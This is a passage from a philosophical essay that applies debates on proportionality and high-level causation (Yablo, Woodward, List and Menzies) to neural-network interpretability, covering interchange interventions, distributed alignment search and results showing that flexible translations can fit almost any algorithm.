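Woodward turned proportionality into advice about choosing variables. In his 2010 version (quoted in full in Franklin-Hall's 2014 paper, *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*), the pattern of dependence between a cause and an effect should ideally convey accurate information about when each state of the effect would occur, and only that information. No two values of the cause variable should go with the same state of the effect. "Red or not red" meets this standard for Sophie, but a list of all the shades does not, because scarlet and crimson both lead to pecking. Woodward considers an explanation that cites scarlet worse than one that cites red, but he still counts scarlet as a cause.

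Christian List and Peter Menzies went further in 2009 and made something like proportionality part of what causation is. On their account, F causes G only if two conditionals are true:

- If F were present, G would be present.
- If F were absent, G would be absent.

On David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, the upper conditional is trivially true when F and G have both occurred, because no other situation is as similar to the actual one as the actual one itself. List and Menzies allow other situations to count as equally similar, so the conditional can still be false. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, illustrates the difference with another pigeon, Alice, who pecks only at scarlet. If there are also crimson targets around, a red target might have been crimson, and Alice would have ignored it. So scarlet caused her to peck, not red.

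Sophie's case gives the opposite result. If her target had not been scarlet, it might have been crimson, and she would still have pecked. Scarlet therefore fails the lower conditional, while red passes both. This contradicts the exclusion principle, on which a sufficient low-level cause rules out a high-level one. List and Menzies call the result *downward exclusion* because the high-level cause excludes its realizer. It occurs when the effect is *realizer-insensitive*, meaning it would have followed however the cause was realized. A monkey's intention to reach for something may be such a case. If the monkey would still have reached when a slightly different pattern of neural firing realized the same intention, then the intention caused the movement, rather than the particular pattern.

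Lei Zhong, who defends a similar account, objected that downward exclusion violates the completeness of physics. McDonnell reports Weslake's reply that a realizer can be sufficient for an effect without being a cause of it in this sense. The same reply works for networks, since List and Menzies can accept that the activations fix the output and deny only that fixing it is enough to cause it.

### The same output at two levels of detail

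Suppose the pair-comparing network receives the input 0.73, 0, 0, 0. No shape has the code 0.73, and the algorithm that Geiger and colleagues match to the network covers only inputs of 0 and 1. But the network's arithmetic works for any number, and "the two numbers in the first pair differ" is a natural extension of "the first two shapes differ".

The gap is a = 0.73 in the first pair and b = 0 in the second. The output is |0.73 − 0| − 0.99 × 0.73 = 0.0073, which is above 0, so the verdict is "different relation". Whenever b is 0, the output is a − 0.99a, or a/100. The alternatives below keep the second pair at 0, 0.

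| First pair | Gap a | First two hidden activations | Raw output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73, 0 | 0.73 | 0.73, 0 | 0.0073 | Different |
| 0, 0.73 | 0.73 | 0, 0.73 | 0.0073 | Different |
| 0.72, 0 | 0.72 | 0.72, 0 | 0.0072 | Different |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Same |

If the effect is the verdict, the network behaves like Sophie. Any other gap above 0, such as 0.72, would also have given "different relation", so "the first pair differs" screens off "the gap is 0.73" and is enough. If the first pair had not differed, the verdict would have been "same relation". When the second pair matches, the first pair's differing is therefore proportional to the verdict, and the size of the gap is surplus detail.

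If the effect is the raw output, the network behaves like Alice. The output would not have been 0.0073 if the first pair had differed by some other amount. The fact that the pair differs is therefore too general, and the cause should include the size of the difference.

Even when the effect is the exact raw output, the cause does not have to be the activations themselves. A gap of 0.73 gives the same raw output whether the activations are (0.73, 0) or (0, 0.73), so the gap screens off the particular activations. A more finely described effect calls for a more finely described cause, but here that cause is still a high-level variable, the gap. Effects can also be described at intermediate levels of detail. If a screen shows the output to two decimal places and the gap is at most 1, the proportional cause of the displayed "0.01" is a gap of about 0.5 or more.

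The question "what caused the output?" is incomplete until we specify what counts as the same output. The answer also depends on which inputs are possible. If each input can only be 0 or 1, the gap is 1 exactly when the pair differs, so both descriptions match the verdict equally well. List and Menzies would then have no reason to exclude the size of the gap.

With a chatbot, the corresponding choice is between the word it prints and the probabilities it computes beforehand. Suppose an experimenter weakens a feature and the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.7. If the chatbot always prints the most probable word, it prints "Yes" both times. Weakening the feature changed the probability but not the word, so an experiment that recorded only words would miss the effect.

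If the program picks words at random, the answer also depends on chance. For example, the program might draw a number between 0 and 1 and print "Yes" if the number is below the probability of "Yes". Weakening the feature lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.7. With the same draw, this changes the word only if the number is between 0.7 and 0.9, which happens a fifth of the time. The feature's full strength was needed for the "Yes" only in those cases, although the change in probability was the same every time.

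### Is a feature to its activations as red is to scarlet?

Yablo's original argument needed more than an analogy. Philosophers call scarlet a *determinate* of the *determinable* red, and he proposed that physical states are determinates of mental ones. Worley (1997), in *Determination and mental causation*, argues that this fails on two common theories of the mind, one that identifies each mental event with a physical event and one that treats mental states as dispositions. Cox (2008), in *Crimson brain, red mind*, lists three requirements that the relation between mind and brain does not meet:

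- Determinates of the same determinable must be incompatible.
- No property can be a determinate of more than one determinable.
- Determinables and their determinates must fall under the same series of ever-wider classes.

The network shows why such requirements are hard to meet. No surface is both scarlet and crimson all over, but a mismatch in the first pair can have two realizers in a single run, one a pair of unequal activations in the first hidden layer and the other the unit in the second whose value is a. The requirement that each determinate have one determinable presumably concerns only determinables that don't include one another, since it would be odd to deny that scarlet is a determinate of both red and coloured. The activations 0.73, 0 still break this requirement, because they realize both "the gap is 0.73" and "the first number is larger", and neither of these includes the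 other.

These objections weaken the claim that features are literally like colours, but they do much less damage to proportionality, because the definitions require only that a more specific state guarantees a more general one, and not the other way round. In a network, that guarantee follows from arithmetic. Yablo's later talk of parts already requires less than determination, and McDonnell separates the principle about detail from his particular analysis of it.

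Menzies, in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, also thinks Yablo's observations show less than Yablo claimed, but he thinks they point towards *contrastive* causation, on which one thing rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. This fits the network well. A gap of 0.73 rather than 0 caused the verdict "different" rather than "same", while a gap of 0.73 rather than 0.72 caused a value of 0.0073 rather than 0.0072 and had no effect on the verdict. Put this way, the two answers about the network don't even appear to conflict.

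### When the effect is a correct answer

Proportionality seems to count against reasons about shapes as causes of the output. The previous section changed what the activations represented from shapes to colours without changing the activations themselves, and the output stayed the same. By Yablo's definition, the inequality of the activations therefore screens off the fact that they represent a difference in shape. He calls the corresponding worry about beliefs "the threat from within", because a state inside the thinker's head seems to displace a belief about the outside world as a cause.

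He answers that proportionality only forbids a cause from being screened off by its own parts. He concedes that it may rule out "thick" beliefs as causes, since having one includes being in a particular internal state, but it doesn't rule out "thin" beliefs, which include no such state. To rule those out too, a critic would need a much stronger principle, *superproportionality*, which requires a cause to screen off every rival candidate and be screened off by none.

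Yablo argues that almost nothing would satisfy the stronger principle. If any candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other, there is a 56% chance that neither of two candidates survives, and a 98% chance that none of five does. He admits that the even odds are arbitrary, but the calculation shows how easily the principle would leave an effect with no cause.

This removes an objection but gives no positive reason to cite the belief. To find one, Yablo looks at effects that depend on how a person's inner state matches the surroundings. For example, a contestant wins a quiz about snack food because his beliefs about snack food are mostly right. Listing the beliefs he used would be too specific, because he would still have won with other questions, or with different facts and correspondingly different beliefs.

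Whether an explanation has to mention what the network's inputs stand for depends on the effect being explained. An explanation of why the output was 0.01 doesn't need to mention shapes, but an explanation of why the network answered *correctly* does. Suppose the input is 1, 0, 0, 0, where 1 stands for a square and 0 for a circle. The correct answer is "different relation". If somebody reversed the code for the second shape only, the same input would describe two squares followed by two circles. The activations and the output would be unchanged, but the answer would be wrong.

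### Would ordinary causes survive?

McDonnell thinks proportionality cannot help against the exclusion argument. It can exclude realizers only if it is a condition on causation itself, but such a condition would make many ordinary causal claims false. It would imply, for example, that hemlock did not cause Socrates' death, because another poison would also have killed him, and that the dog's bark did not wake the baby, because a slammed door would also have done so.

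List and Menzies could reply that this depends on whether another poison was at hand. McDonnell answers that they reached their verdict about Sophie without knowing whether a crimson target was at hand. A defender could also say that the claims about hemlock and barking are false but acceptable in conversation. But philosophers test theories of causation against such claims, so a theory that rejects them wholesale undermines its own support.

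In another case, Suzy throws the only rock and breaks a window. If she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have, and he never misses. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window. But the window would have broken without it, so her throw fails List and Menzies's second condition. The more general "a child threw the rock" passes. Woodward gets the usual answer, that Suzy's throw was the cause, by holding fixed the fact that Billy did not throw. Zhong can't easily do the same, because in Sophie's case he lets crimson replace scarlet instead of holding crimson's absence fixed.

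Interpretability experiments raise a further problem for the strong form. An experimenter always overwrites activations with particular numbers. Suppose she starts from the input 0, 0, 0, 0, sets the first hidden activation to 0.73, and sees the verdict change from "same" to "different". If 0.72 is a relevant alternative, List and Menzies must deny that setting the activation to 0.73 caused the change. But if her only intervention didn't cause the change, it is hard to see how the experiment could be evidence that the mismatch is a cause.

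McDonnell prefers to treat proportionality as a virtue of explanations, one that other considerations can outweigh. But the exclusion argument concerns causes, so on this reading proportionality does not answer it. Tiehen (2011) reaches a compatible conclusion in *Disproportional mental causation*, arguing that mental states sometimes cause effects to which they are not proportional, and that only theories on which mental states do not compete with their realizers can allow this.

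The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* identifies a further gap. Even if a realizer is not a difference-maker, it is still sufficient for the effect, so a critic can restate the exclusion principle in terms of sufficiency alone. Someone then has to argue that this version is false. Proportionality might form part of a sufficient condition for causal relevance, but it would still not explain why two sufficient candidates are unproblematic. Bennett's test and the amended account of interventions explain more of this, and neither relies on proportionality. The remaining use of proportionality is to choose among descriptions when more than one cites a cause.

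### Red against scarlet, or against cyan?

Franklin-Hall doubts that Woodward's condition can favour one level over another. Its defenders usually compare "red or not red" with "scarlet or not scarlet", which fails because it wrongly implies that Sophie would ignore crimson. But a low-level variable could instead have just two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value goes with exactly one state of the effect. By Woodward's wording, "red or not red" does no better, so his condition doesn't favour either level.

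The same trick works on the network, where "the gap is 0.73 or 0" and "the gap is above 0 or it is 0" both match the verdicts "different" and "same" perfectly.

Requiring the values to cover all the ways the effect could come about would rule out using only scarlet and cyan, which leave out every other colour, but it would favour causes that no scientist would cite. Sophie would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum, so the best cause would be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation". To explain a shortage of rabbits, an ecologist would have to replace the rise in foxes with a list that also included floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes.

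Franklin-Hall considers adding *stability*, the virtue of holding under many background conditions. Seeing red leads to pecking only if there is light, and food does so only if, for example, the air carries its smell. The long list needs all these conditions at once, so it is less stable than "red". But one can write the conditions into the list (red with light, or food with moving air, and so on). The resulting variable is as stable as a law of physics, though it specifies little more than that the pigeon was in one of the states in which it pecks.

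Most replies restrict the variables. One restriction allows only *natural* properties, those that mark real divisions in the world. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* reports Gómez Sánchez's case against this restriction. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red and at yellow, and physicists discover that all red or yellow objects, and no others, reflect a special kind of photon that the pigeon's eye does not detect. "Red or yellow" would then be quite natural, yet it seems no better as a cause than before. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, develops a version of proportionality that is closer to Yablo's but still leaves room for the causes cited in the special sciences, and weighs proportionality against the bad kind of disjunctiveness.

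Woodward looks instead to how scientists choose variables. He would keep factors apart if they act through distinct pathways and one can change each without changing the other. Both conditions hold in the small network. If only the first pair differs, its gap reaches the output through the first and third units of the second hidden layer, and if only the second pair differs, its gap goes through the second and fourth. An experimenter can also set each gap separately. So there is good reason not to merge the gaps into "exactly one pair differs", although that phrase covers every input of 0s and 1s that yields "different relation". In trained networks, pathways may be much harder to tell apart.

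Proportionality also doesn't settle every comparison between levels. Franklin-Hall distinguishes a coarser description of one cause from an account that describes the parts of the mechanism. The second lets us answer every what-if question that the first does, and more. A complete record of a forward pass, together with the weights needed to rerun it, is an account of the second kind. If we judge accounts by how many what-if questions they let us answer, this record is better than "the first pair differs", however much of its detail is unnecessary.

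A perfect match between a variable and an effect also doesn't show that the variable causes the effect. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* gives the example of a coin that makes a certain sound when it lands. The coin's value depends reliably on its size and shape, so if the value had been different, the sound would probably have been different too. But the value did not cause the sound. Similarly, the idle copy of the gap described in the first section does not cause the verdict, even though it matches the verdict as well as the real gap does for every input with a matching second pair.

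### Detail that stops mattering

In later work, Woodward drops the demand that different values of the cause always go with different effects. Proportionality now permits coarse variables without requiring them. The obvious objection is that a complete physical description would then satisfy proportionality best. Woodward replies that nobody has such a description of a brain or an economy, so the best explanations people can give are high-level. This reply does not apply to neural networks, because researchers have every weight and activation.

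The notion of *conditional irrelevance* from his *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) does carry over. Low-level variables are conditionally irrelevant to an effect, given some high-level variables, if changing the low-level variables can change the effect but makes no difference when the high-level variables keep the same values.

When b is 0, the first two hidden activations are relevant to the raw output, since setting both to 0 changes it. But once the gap is known to be 0.73, it makes no difference which activation is 0.73 and which is 0. If the effect is the verdict, the gap's exact size doesn't matter either, as long as it is above 0. There is therefore a reason to leave out these details even when they are known. The same reasoning applies when interpretability researchers find that a feature splits into several finer ones. The finer distinctions are worth keeping only if they still matter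 to the chosen effect once the strength of the coarse feature is known.

Conditional irrelevance can fail when the background changes. The network wrongly answers "different relation" for two mismatched pairs when one gap is more than 199 times the other. If the second pair's gap is 1, the output therefore depends on the size of the first gap, which the description "the first pair differs" leaves out.

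*Causal feature learning* turns the idea into a procedure for building variables. Chalupka and colleagues developed it for computer vision, where a researcher might want to know which property of the pixels in an image makes a self-driving car stop. The method starts from a space of low-level states and groups two states together exactly when forcing the system into either one would give the effect the same probabilities. For Sophie, the space might be the hues from 0 to 360 degrees. She pecks with probability 1 at every red hue and probability 0 at every other hue, so the method produces two groups, red and not red.

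*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* builds a general account of proportionality on this. The instruction "make the target red" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a shade, but its effect is *determinate* if every shade of red gives the same probability of pecking. A proportional cause is the most general one whose effects are determinate. On this account, the claim that Sophie pecks at any red target and at no other is more informative than the claim that she pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, because the first implies the second but the second doesn't imply the first.

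That seems a better defence than an appeal to simplicity, because it identifies what the low-level claim lacks. It applies directly to the network, where "any gap above 0 gives 'different'" entails "a gap of 0.73 gives 'different'", as long as the second pair matches.

The method's results depend on whether a chatbot chooses its words at random. Suppose two patterns of activation give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. If the program always prints the most probable word, both patterns produce "Yes" and the method merges them. If it picks a word at random according to the probabilities, the method keeps the patterns apart because they give "Yes" different chances of being printed, even though the effect being explained is still the printed word. Two patterns in a large network will rarely give exactly equal probabilities, so anyone who used the method there would probably have to decide how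 small a difference to ignore.

The method has a more serious problem when the space of states is larger. If it is applied to the whole first hidden layer of the small network, with the verdict as the effect, it merges all the states that lead to "different relation" into one value and all the states that lead to "same relation" into another. The resulting variable merely restates the verdict, and B1 and B2 no longer appear. This is a small example of Franklin-Hall's objection.

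They come back under a stricter test of the first pair alone, which merges two states of its hidden units only if they lead to the same verdict *whatever the second pair is*. For inputs of 0 and 1, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong together, because both give "different" when the second pair matches and "same" when it doesn't. The state (0, 0) does the opposite. These two groups are the two values of B1. For inputs of any size, the same test never merges two different gaps, because some second pair always gives them different verdicts. So whether the first pair differs is all that matters about it when the inputs are shapes, but not when they can be arbitrary numbers.

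## How can a high-level cause be tested inside a network?

The small network has so few states that we could sort them into the two values of B1 by hand. A trained network has far too many, so researchers usually start by proposing an algorithm instead. They then guess where in the network its variables might be and check whether changing those parts has the effects that the algorithm predicts.

### What has to match

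Call the network L and the algorithm H. Write L_i for the network under an intervention i, and Run(L_i) for the values of all its variables after a run. A translation between the two has two parts. The first, τ, turns a state of the network into values of the high-level variables. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

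τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both routes must end at the same high-level values. Geiger and colleagues also require τ and ω to reach every state of the algorithm and every intervention on it, so that no part of the algorithm lacks a counterpart in the network.

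In the simplest case, called *constructive abstraction*, each high-level variable has its own group of units, and no unit belongs to two groups. The small network meets this condition with the following translation.

| High-level variable | Units | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| The four shapes | x1 to x4 | Unchanged |
| B1 | h1 and h2 | True if they are equal |
| B2 | h3 and h4 | True if they are equal |
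| The answer | y | "Same relation" if y is 0 or less |
| None | k1 to k4 | Ignored |

Without interventions, the rival algorithm that checks for an even total would pass as well.

### One swap, step by step

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. We run the network on both and copy some activations from the source run into the base run. To test B2, we use 1, 0, 1, 1 as the base and 0, 0, 1, 0 as the source, and copy the activations of the third and fourth hidden units.

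| Step | Base run | Source run | Base run after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| First hidden layer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Gaps a and b | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output | 0.01 (different) | 0.01 (different) | 0 (same) |

In the algorithm, B1 is false and B2 is true for the base input, and B2 is false for the source input. Copying the source's value of B2 into the base run makes both variables false, so the algorithm's answer changes to "same relation", as the network's did. Neither input gets that answer in an ordinary run, so the swap can't have just copied the source's answer.

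The source 0, 0, 0, 1 also makes B2 false, but with activations 0, 1 instead of 1, 0. Copying those into the base run gives an output of 0 again. If the two sources had led to different outputs, B2 would have left out a detail that affects the output. Running many swaps therefore tests whether the low-level details are conditionally irrelevant to the output, given the high-level variables.

Researchers summarize the results as *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The sixteen inputs form 256 pairs of base and source, and for B2 the small network gives the algorithm's answer on all of them.

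The score drops if we look for a variable in the wrong place. Suppose an experimenter assumes that B1 depends only on h1 and so leaves h2 out of the swap. The network then matches the algorithm on 176 of the 256 pairs, or 69%, while guessing would match about half. Every failure involves a base or a source that begins 0, 1, because h2 is active only on those inputs. An experimenter who tested none of these inputs would see 144 matches in 144 pairs and conclude that B1 depends only on h1. A score therefore applies only to the inputs tested, and an average can hide a group of inputs on which the hypothesis always fails.

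When the score is slightly below 100%, we could get a perfect match by writing the small network's failure on very lopsided gaps into the algorithm as an exception. But then the network would be running the amended algorithm correctly, and we could no longer say it had made a mistake. Geiger and colleagues think the simpler, slightly inaccurate algorithm may be the better explanation in such cases, partly because it is more likely to help with prediction.

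### Variables spread over many units

A trained network is unlikely to keep B1 in two units of its own, because training tends to produce overlapping codes, in which each unit carries part of several variables. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study of a network trained on the shape puzzle found no groups of units that matched the algorithm, but found a match after rotating a layer's activations.

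To see how a rotation can help, suppose a network stores the two gaps in units u = (a − b)/√2 and v = (a + b)/√2.

| Run | u and v | a and b | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 | Different |
| Source | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1 | Different |
| Base with u from the source | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1 | Different |
| Base with v from the source | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 | Different |
| Base with b from the source | 0, 1.41 | 1, 1 | Same |

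The values a and b are u and v expressed along axes rotated by 45 degrees. If we rotate to the a and b axes, copy b, and rotate back, the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Copying u instead transfers both gaps, and copying v changes nothing, so an experimenter who swapped only single units would never see the answer change and might wrongly conclude that the network does not compare pairs.

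In a real layer nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, a method that Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others developed, finds one by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of rotated coordinates to reserve for each high-level variable.
2. Draw a base and a source, make the intervention in the algorithm, and record its answer.
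3. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the activations in the chosen layer, copy the reserved coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and finish the run.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly, so that the network gives a higher probability to the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat with many pairs, then measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

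The procedure never checks what the reserved coordinates stand for. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that the procedure relies only on the answers, and that researchers take a rotation that produces the right answers as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

### What rotations find in trained networks

Sutter and colleagues repeated the shape experiment. Each shape was a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so an input had sixteen numbers, and the network had three hidden layers of sixteen units. After training on about a million examples it answered more than 99% of test inputs correctly. They then tested three algorithms:

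- Compare the shapes in each pair, then compare the two results.
- Compare the first pair, then do everything else in one step.
- Copy the first shape, then do everything else in one step.

For each algorithm, they trained the translation on 1.28 million swaps and measured its accuracy on 10,000 others, in ten separate runs. With 10,000 test swaps, the sampling error is at most about one percentage point.

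Swapping unrotated units generally gave the worst scores. With rotations, both algorithms that compare pairs scored well in the early layers and much worse in the third. The algorithm that copies the first shape stayed near 50% throughout. We might conclude that the network compares the pairs early on, has merged the results by the third layer, and never uses a separate record of the first shape.

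The same group also tested Pythia language models, which come with saved copies from different stages of training. In the task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave a mango to somebody. The model should continue with "Juana". If we call the first person named A and the second B, the names, including the answer, come in the order ABBA. If Juana had been the giver, the order would have been ABAB and the right answer "Kristi".

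The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the pattern. The algorithm answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA, so copying the variable from an ABAB source into an ABBA base should change the answer from A to B. The experimenters made this swap in the middle layer of each model, reserved half of that layer's dimensions for the variable, and trained each translation on a million swaps.

The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. The score for linear translations rose in a similar way and came close to perfect only at the end of training. We would hope to see this pattern if the method detects an algorithm that the model learns during training.

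### When any translation is allowed

The definition of abstraction does not limit translations to rotations. Geiger and colleagues give an example of what can happen without that limit, using a model with two inner variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches. D2 records whether the relation is the same in both pairs, and is computed from all four inputs in one step. The model's output is a copy of D2, so D1 has no effect on it.

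We can recode the two variables by letting B1 equal D1 and letting B2 be true when D1 and D2 agree, which happens exactly when the second pair matches. The recoding loses no information, since we can recover D1 and D2 from B1 and B2, and it turns the model into the pair-comparing algorithm. But setting B1 to false now requires us to set D1 to false and also replace the rule for D2 with "true if the second pair does not match". The idle variable, D1, seems to affect the answer only because this intervention also changes the rule for D2, which does affect it.

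Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general result. If a translation can be any one-to-one recoding of each layer, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are *countable*, meaning that one could number them first, second, third and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
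3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer, with no tie for first place.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem is about the interventions that researchers use in practice. These set variables only to values that some input would produce, either alone or together with an earlier swap.

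The recoding in the proof works like a lookup table. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, one reserved for a high-level variable and one spare. The recoding labels the state for input number 7 as (7, 7) and the state for input number 12 as (12, 12), so each coordinate alone identifies the input. With input 7 as the base, copying the reserved coordinate from input 12 gives (12, 7).

No ordinary run has the label (12, 7), so we can choose which activations it stands for. From the two numbers, we can identify the base and the source and work out what the algorithm would answer after the intervention. We then choose activations that make the network give that answer.

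The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. A tiny change to them doesn't change the winning answer, so there are uncountably many. There are only countably many labels, so there is always an unused activation to assign, and the recoding stays one-to-one. The proof then repeats this step at the next layer.

Constructing this table performs the entire algorithm. The network contributes little more than the ability to produce each answer from some state. Sutter and colleagues call the result a form of extreme overfitting.

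The theorem does not apply to the small network because the network breaks the second assumption. Its first hidden layer is 0, 0, 0, 0 for both the input 1, 1, 0, 0 and the input 0, 0, 0, 0. Suppose the first input is the base and the second is the source. In the algorithm that copies the first shape, replacing that shape gives 0, 1, 0, 0, so the answer becomes "different relation". But the network's two hidden states are identical, so copying part of one into the other changes nothing under any recoding, and the output stays at 0. No translation can therefore make this algorithm fit the network.

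Trained networks seem less likely to discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million inputs through their shape network and found no two with the same activations. However, the distance between the nearest two inputs fell from about 0.085 at the input to about 0.0003 in the third layer, where the nearest two with different answers were still about 0.089 apart. The network had nearly erased the differences that didn't matter to its answer, but a recoding that can magnify tiny differences could still use them. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps all inputs apart before training, with probability 1, if we treat its weights as exact real numbers.

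The theorem revives a worry about computation in general that Hilary Putnam raised in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. They argued that claims about which computation a physical object carries out are trivial if any mapping between its states and the computation's steps is allowed. David Chalmers replied that the object must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. The recodings in the theorem satisfy that kind of requirement, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, so causal structure alone doesn't remove the triviality.

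### How flexible translations score

A proof that such a recoding exists doesn't guarantee that anyone would find it in practice. To test this, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a small neural network that can run in reverse, and trained it in the same way.

In the trained shape network, the two algorithms that compare pairs now scored almost perfectly in all three layers. Their scores no longer dropped in the third layer, so they no longer gave evidence about where the comparison takes place. In untrained networks with random weights, the most flexible translation still scored above 80% for the algorithm that compares both pairs.

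The algorithm that copies the first shape still scored around 50%, which seems to contradict the theorem. A further experiment suggests that the translation was not flexible enough. When the researchers trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it scored more than 99% on those swaps. With all 1.28 million, it didn't exceed 55% even on its training data.

Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found these translations "strikingly difficult" to identify. That description fits the copying algorithm but hardly fits the others.

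The most informative experiment uses networks whose algorithm the researchers chose in advance. Given three pairs of shapes, the network should answer "true" if the second pair matches and at least one of the other two pairs does as well. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third both do, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third does, and answers "true" if both checks succeed. The two algorithms give the same answer on every input.

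Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second, by including swaps in the training so that particular units had to carry the algorithm's variables. Then they froze the networks and tested both algorithms on each. With linear translations, the algorithm a network was trained to use scored perfectly in the relevant layer, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in the first set of networks and about 0.65 in the second. With flexible translations, the wrong algorithm scored as well as the right one, or almost as well, so only the linear test could identify which algorithm a network was trained to use.

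In the language models, a flexible translation scored nearly perfectly on the 410-million-weight model before training and at every stage of it. It also scored perfectly on untrained models of every other size. The algorithm could be aligned even with the two smallest models, which never learned the task, although less accurately once they had finished training.

The theorem is still relevant to an untrained model, even though it assumes that the network solves the task. That assumption matters for runs without an intervention, where the network must produce the right answer unaided. In the shape experiments, every run that counted towards the score included a swap, so a flexible translation can supply the right answers during the swaps even though the network gets the ordinary cases wrong. Reporting the network's unaided accuracy beside the score would at least reveal those errors.

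### Several explanations that all pass

Forbidding elaborate translations doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One function was XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Its network had two hidden layers of three units.

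They tested two ways of working. In the first, a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for units that match its variables under swaps, as in the experiments above. In the second, a researcher looks for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the same answers as the whole, and only then asks what its units compute. Neither led to a single explanation:

- More than one algorithm matched the same network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.
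- A single algorithm matched several different groups of units equally well.
- Many circuits reproduced the network's answers without error.
- A single circuit had several consistent interpretations.

For XOR, trying only two algorithms was enough to find perfect matches for both. Two algorithms can compute XOR with different inner variables and still give the same answers. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then returns "true" if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether the first input alone is true and whether the second alone is, then returns "true" if either check succeeds.

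A wrong hypothesis about a network with two binary inputs has few chances to fail, because the network has only four possible inputs and sixteen pairs of base and source. Larger tasks allow many more tests but also many more hypotheses, and we can't tell from results on tiny networks which effect is larger.

Méloux and colleagues don't require an explanation to be unique. Descriptions at different levels of detail can coexist, as with the small network's verdict and raw output. But they deliberately compared explanations that had the same goal and level of detail but differed on the steps or their location. They suggest that researchers might settle for explanations that allow prediction and control, adopt stricter criteria, or require several kinds of evidence to agree.

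This result seems less damaging than the theorem to the claim that high-level variables are causes. When two groupings of a network's units both pass, changing the activations in either group changes the answer as its algorithm predicts. We can accept that both make a difference to the answer and give up the claim that one of them is *the* algorithm. With an unrestricted recoding, even the claim that the variables make a difference is suspect, because the recoding itself puts the network in the state that gives the desired answer.

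### Should translations be linear?

An obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. The proof then fails, because no rotation can act as a lookup table. There is also some reason to think that linear translations find the quantities the network uses. A unit first computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can read a quantity stored along a direction in one step. A quantity that only an elaborate recoding can extract may be present but unavailable to the later layers.

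Geiger and colleagues list many studies that found variables with linear methods, on tasks ranging from arithmetic to sentiment and grammar. They know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has been found to be encoded non-linearly. But all these studies relied on the assumption that linear methods would find any variable that was present, so they would have missed exceptions.

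Smaller networks provide exceptions. In one reported case, small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, learned to repeat a series of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the activation along that direction. When a symbol appeared twice, both occurrences lay on the same line, so no rotation could separate them.

Other apparent exceptions depend on what "linear" means. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this circle as evidence for non-linear codes, while Geiger and colleagues count it as a linear feature with more than one dimension. The circle lies in a plane, which a linear translation can pick out even though no single direction orders all seven days.

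Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear translations for their language models because the linear scores rose as the models learned the task, but they admit they can't turn this preference into a formal argument. It would also be circular to trust only linear scores and then use them to show that the code is linear. And linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may have learned part of the task themselves.

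A similar dispute arose over how powerful the probes trained on activations should be, since a powerful probe can find almost anything and a weak one can miss information that is there. Some researchers compared a probe's accuracy with its ability to memorize arbitrary labels, and others measured its accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues say the dispute was never settled, and they see the choice of translation as the same problem.

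### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some translation satisfies the definition. We could, in principle, use even a contrived translation to make the network behave as the algorithm would after any intervention. But they deny that every implementation in this sense explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also let us predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to find the translation.

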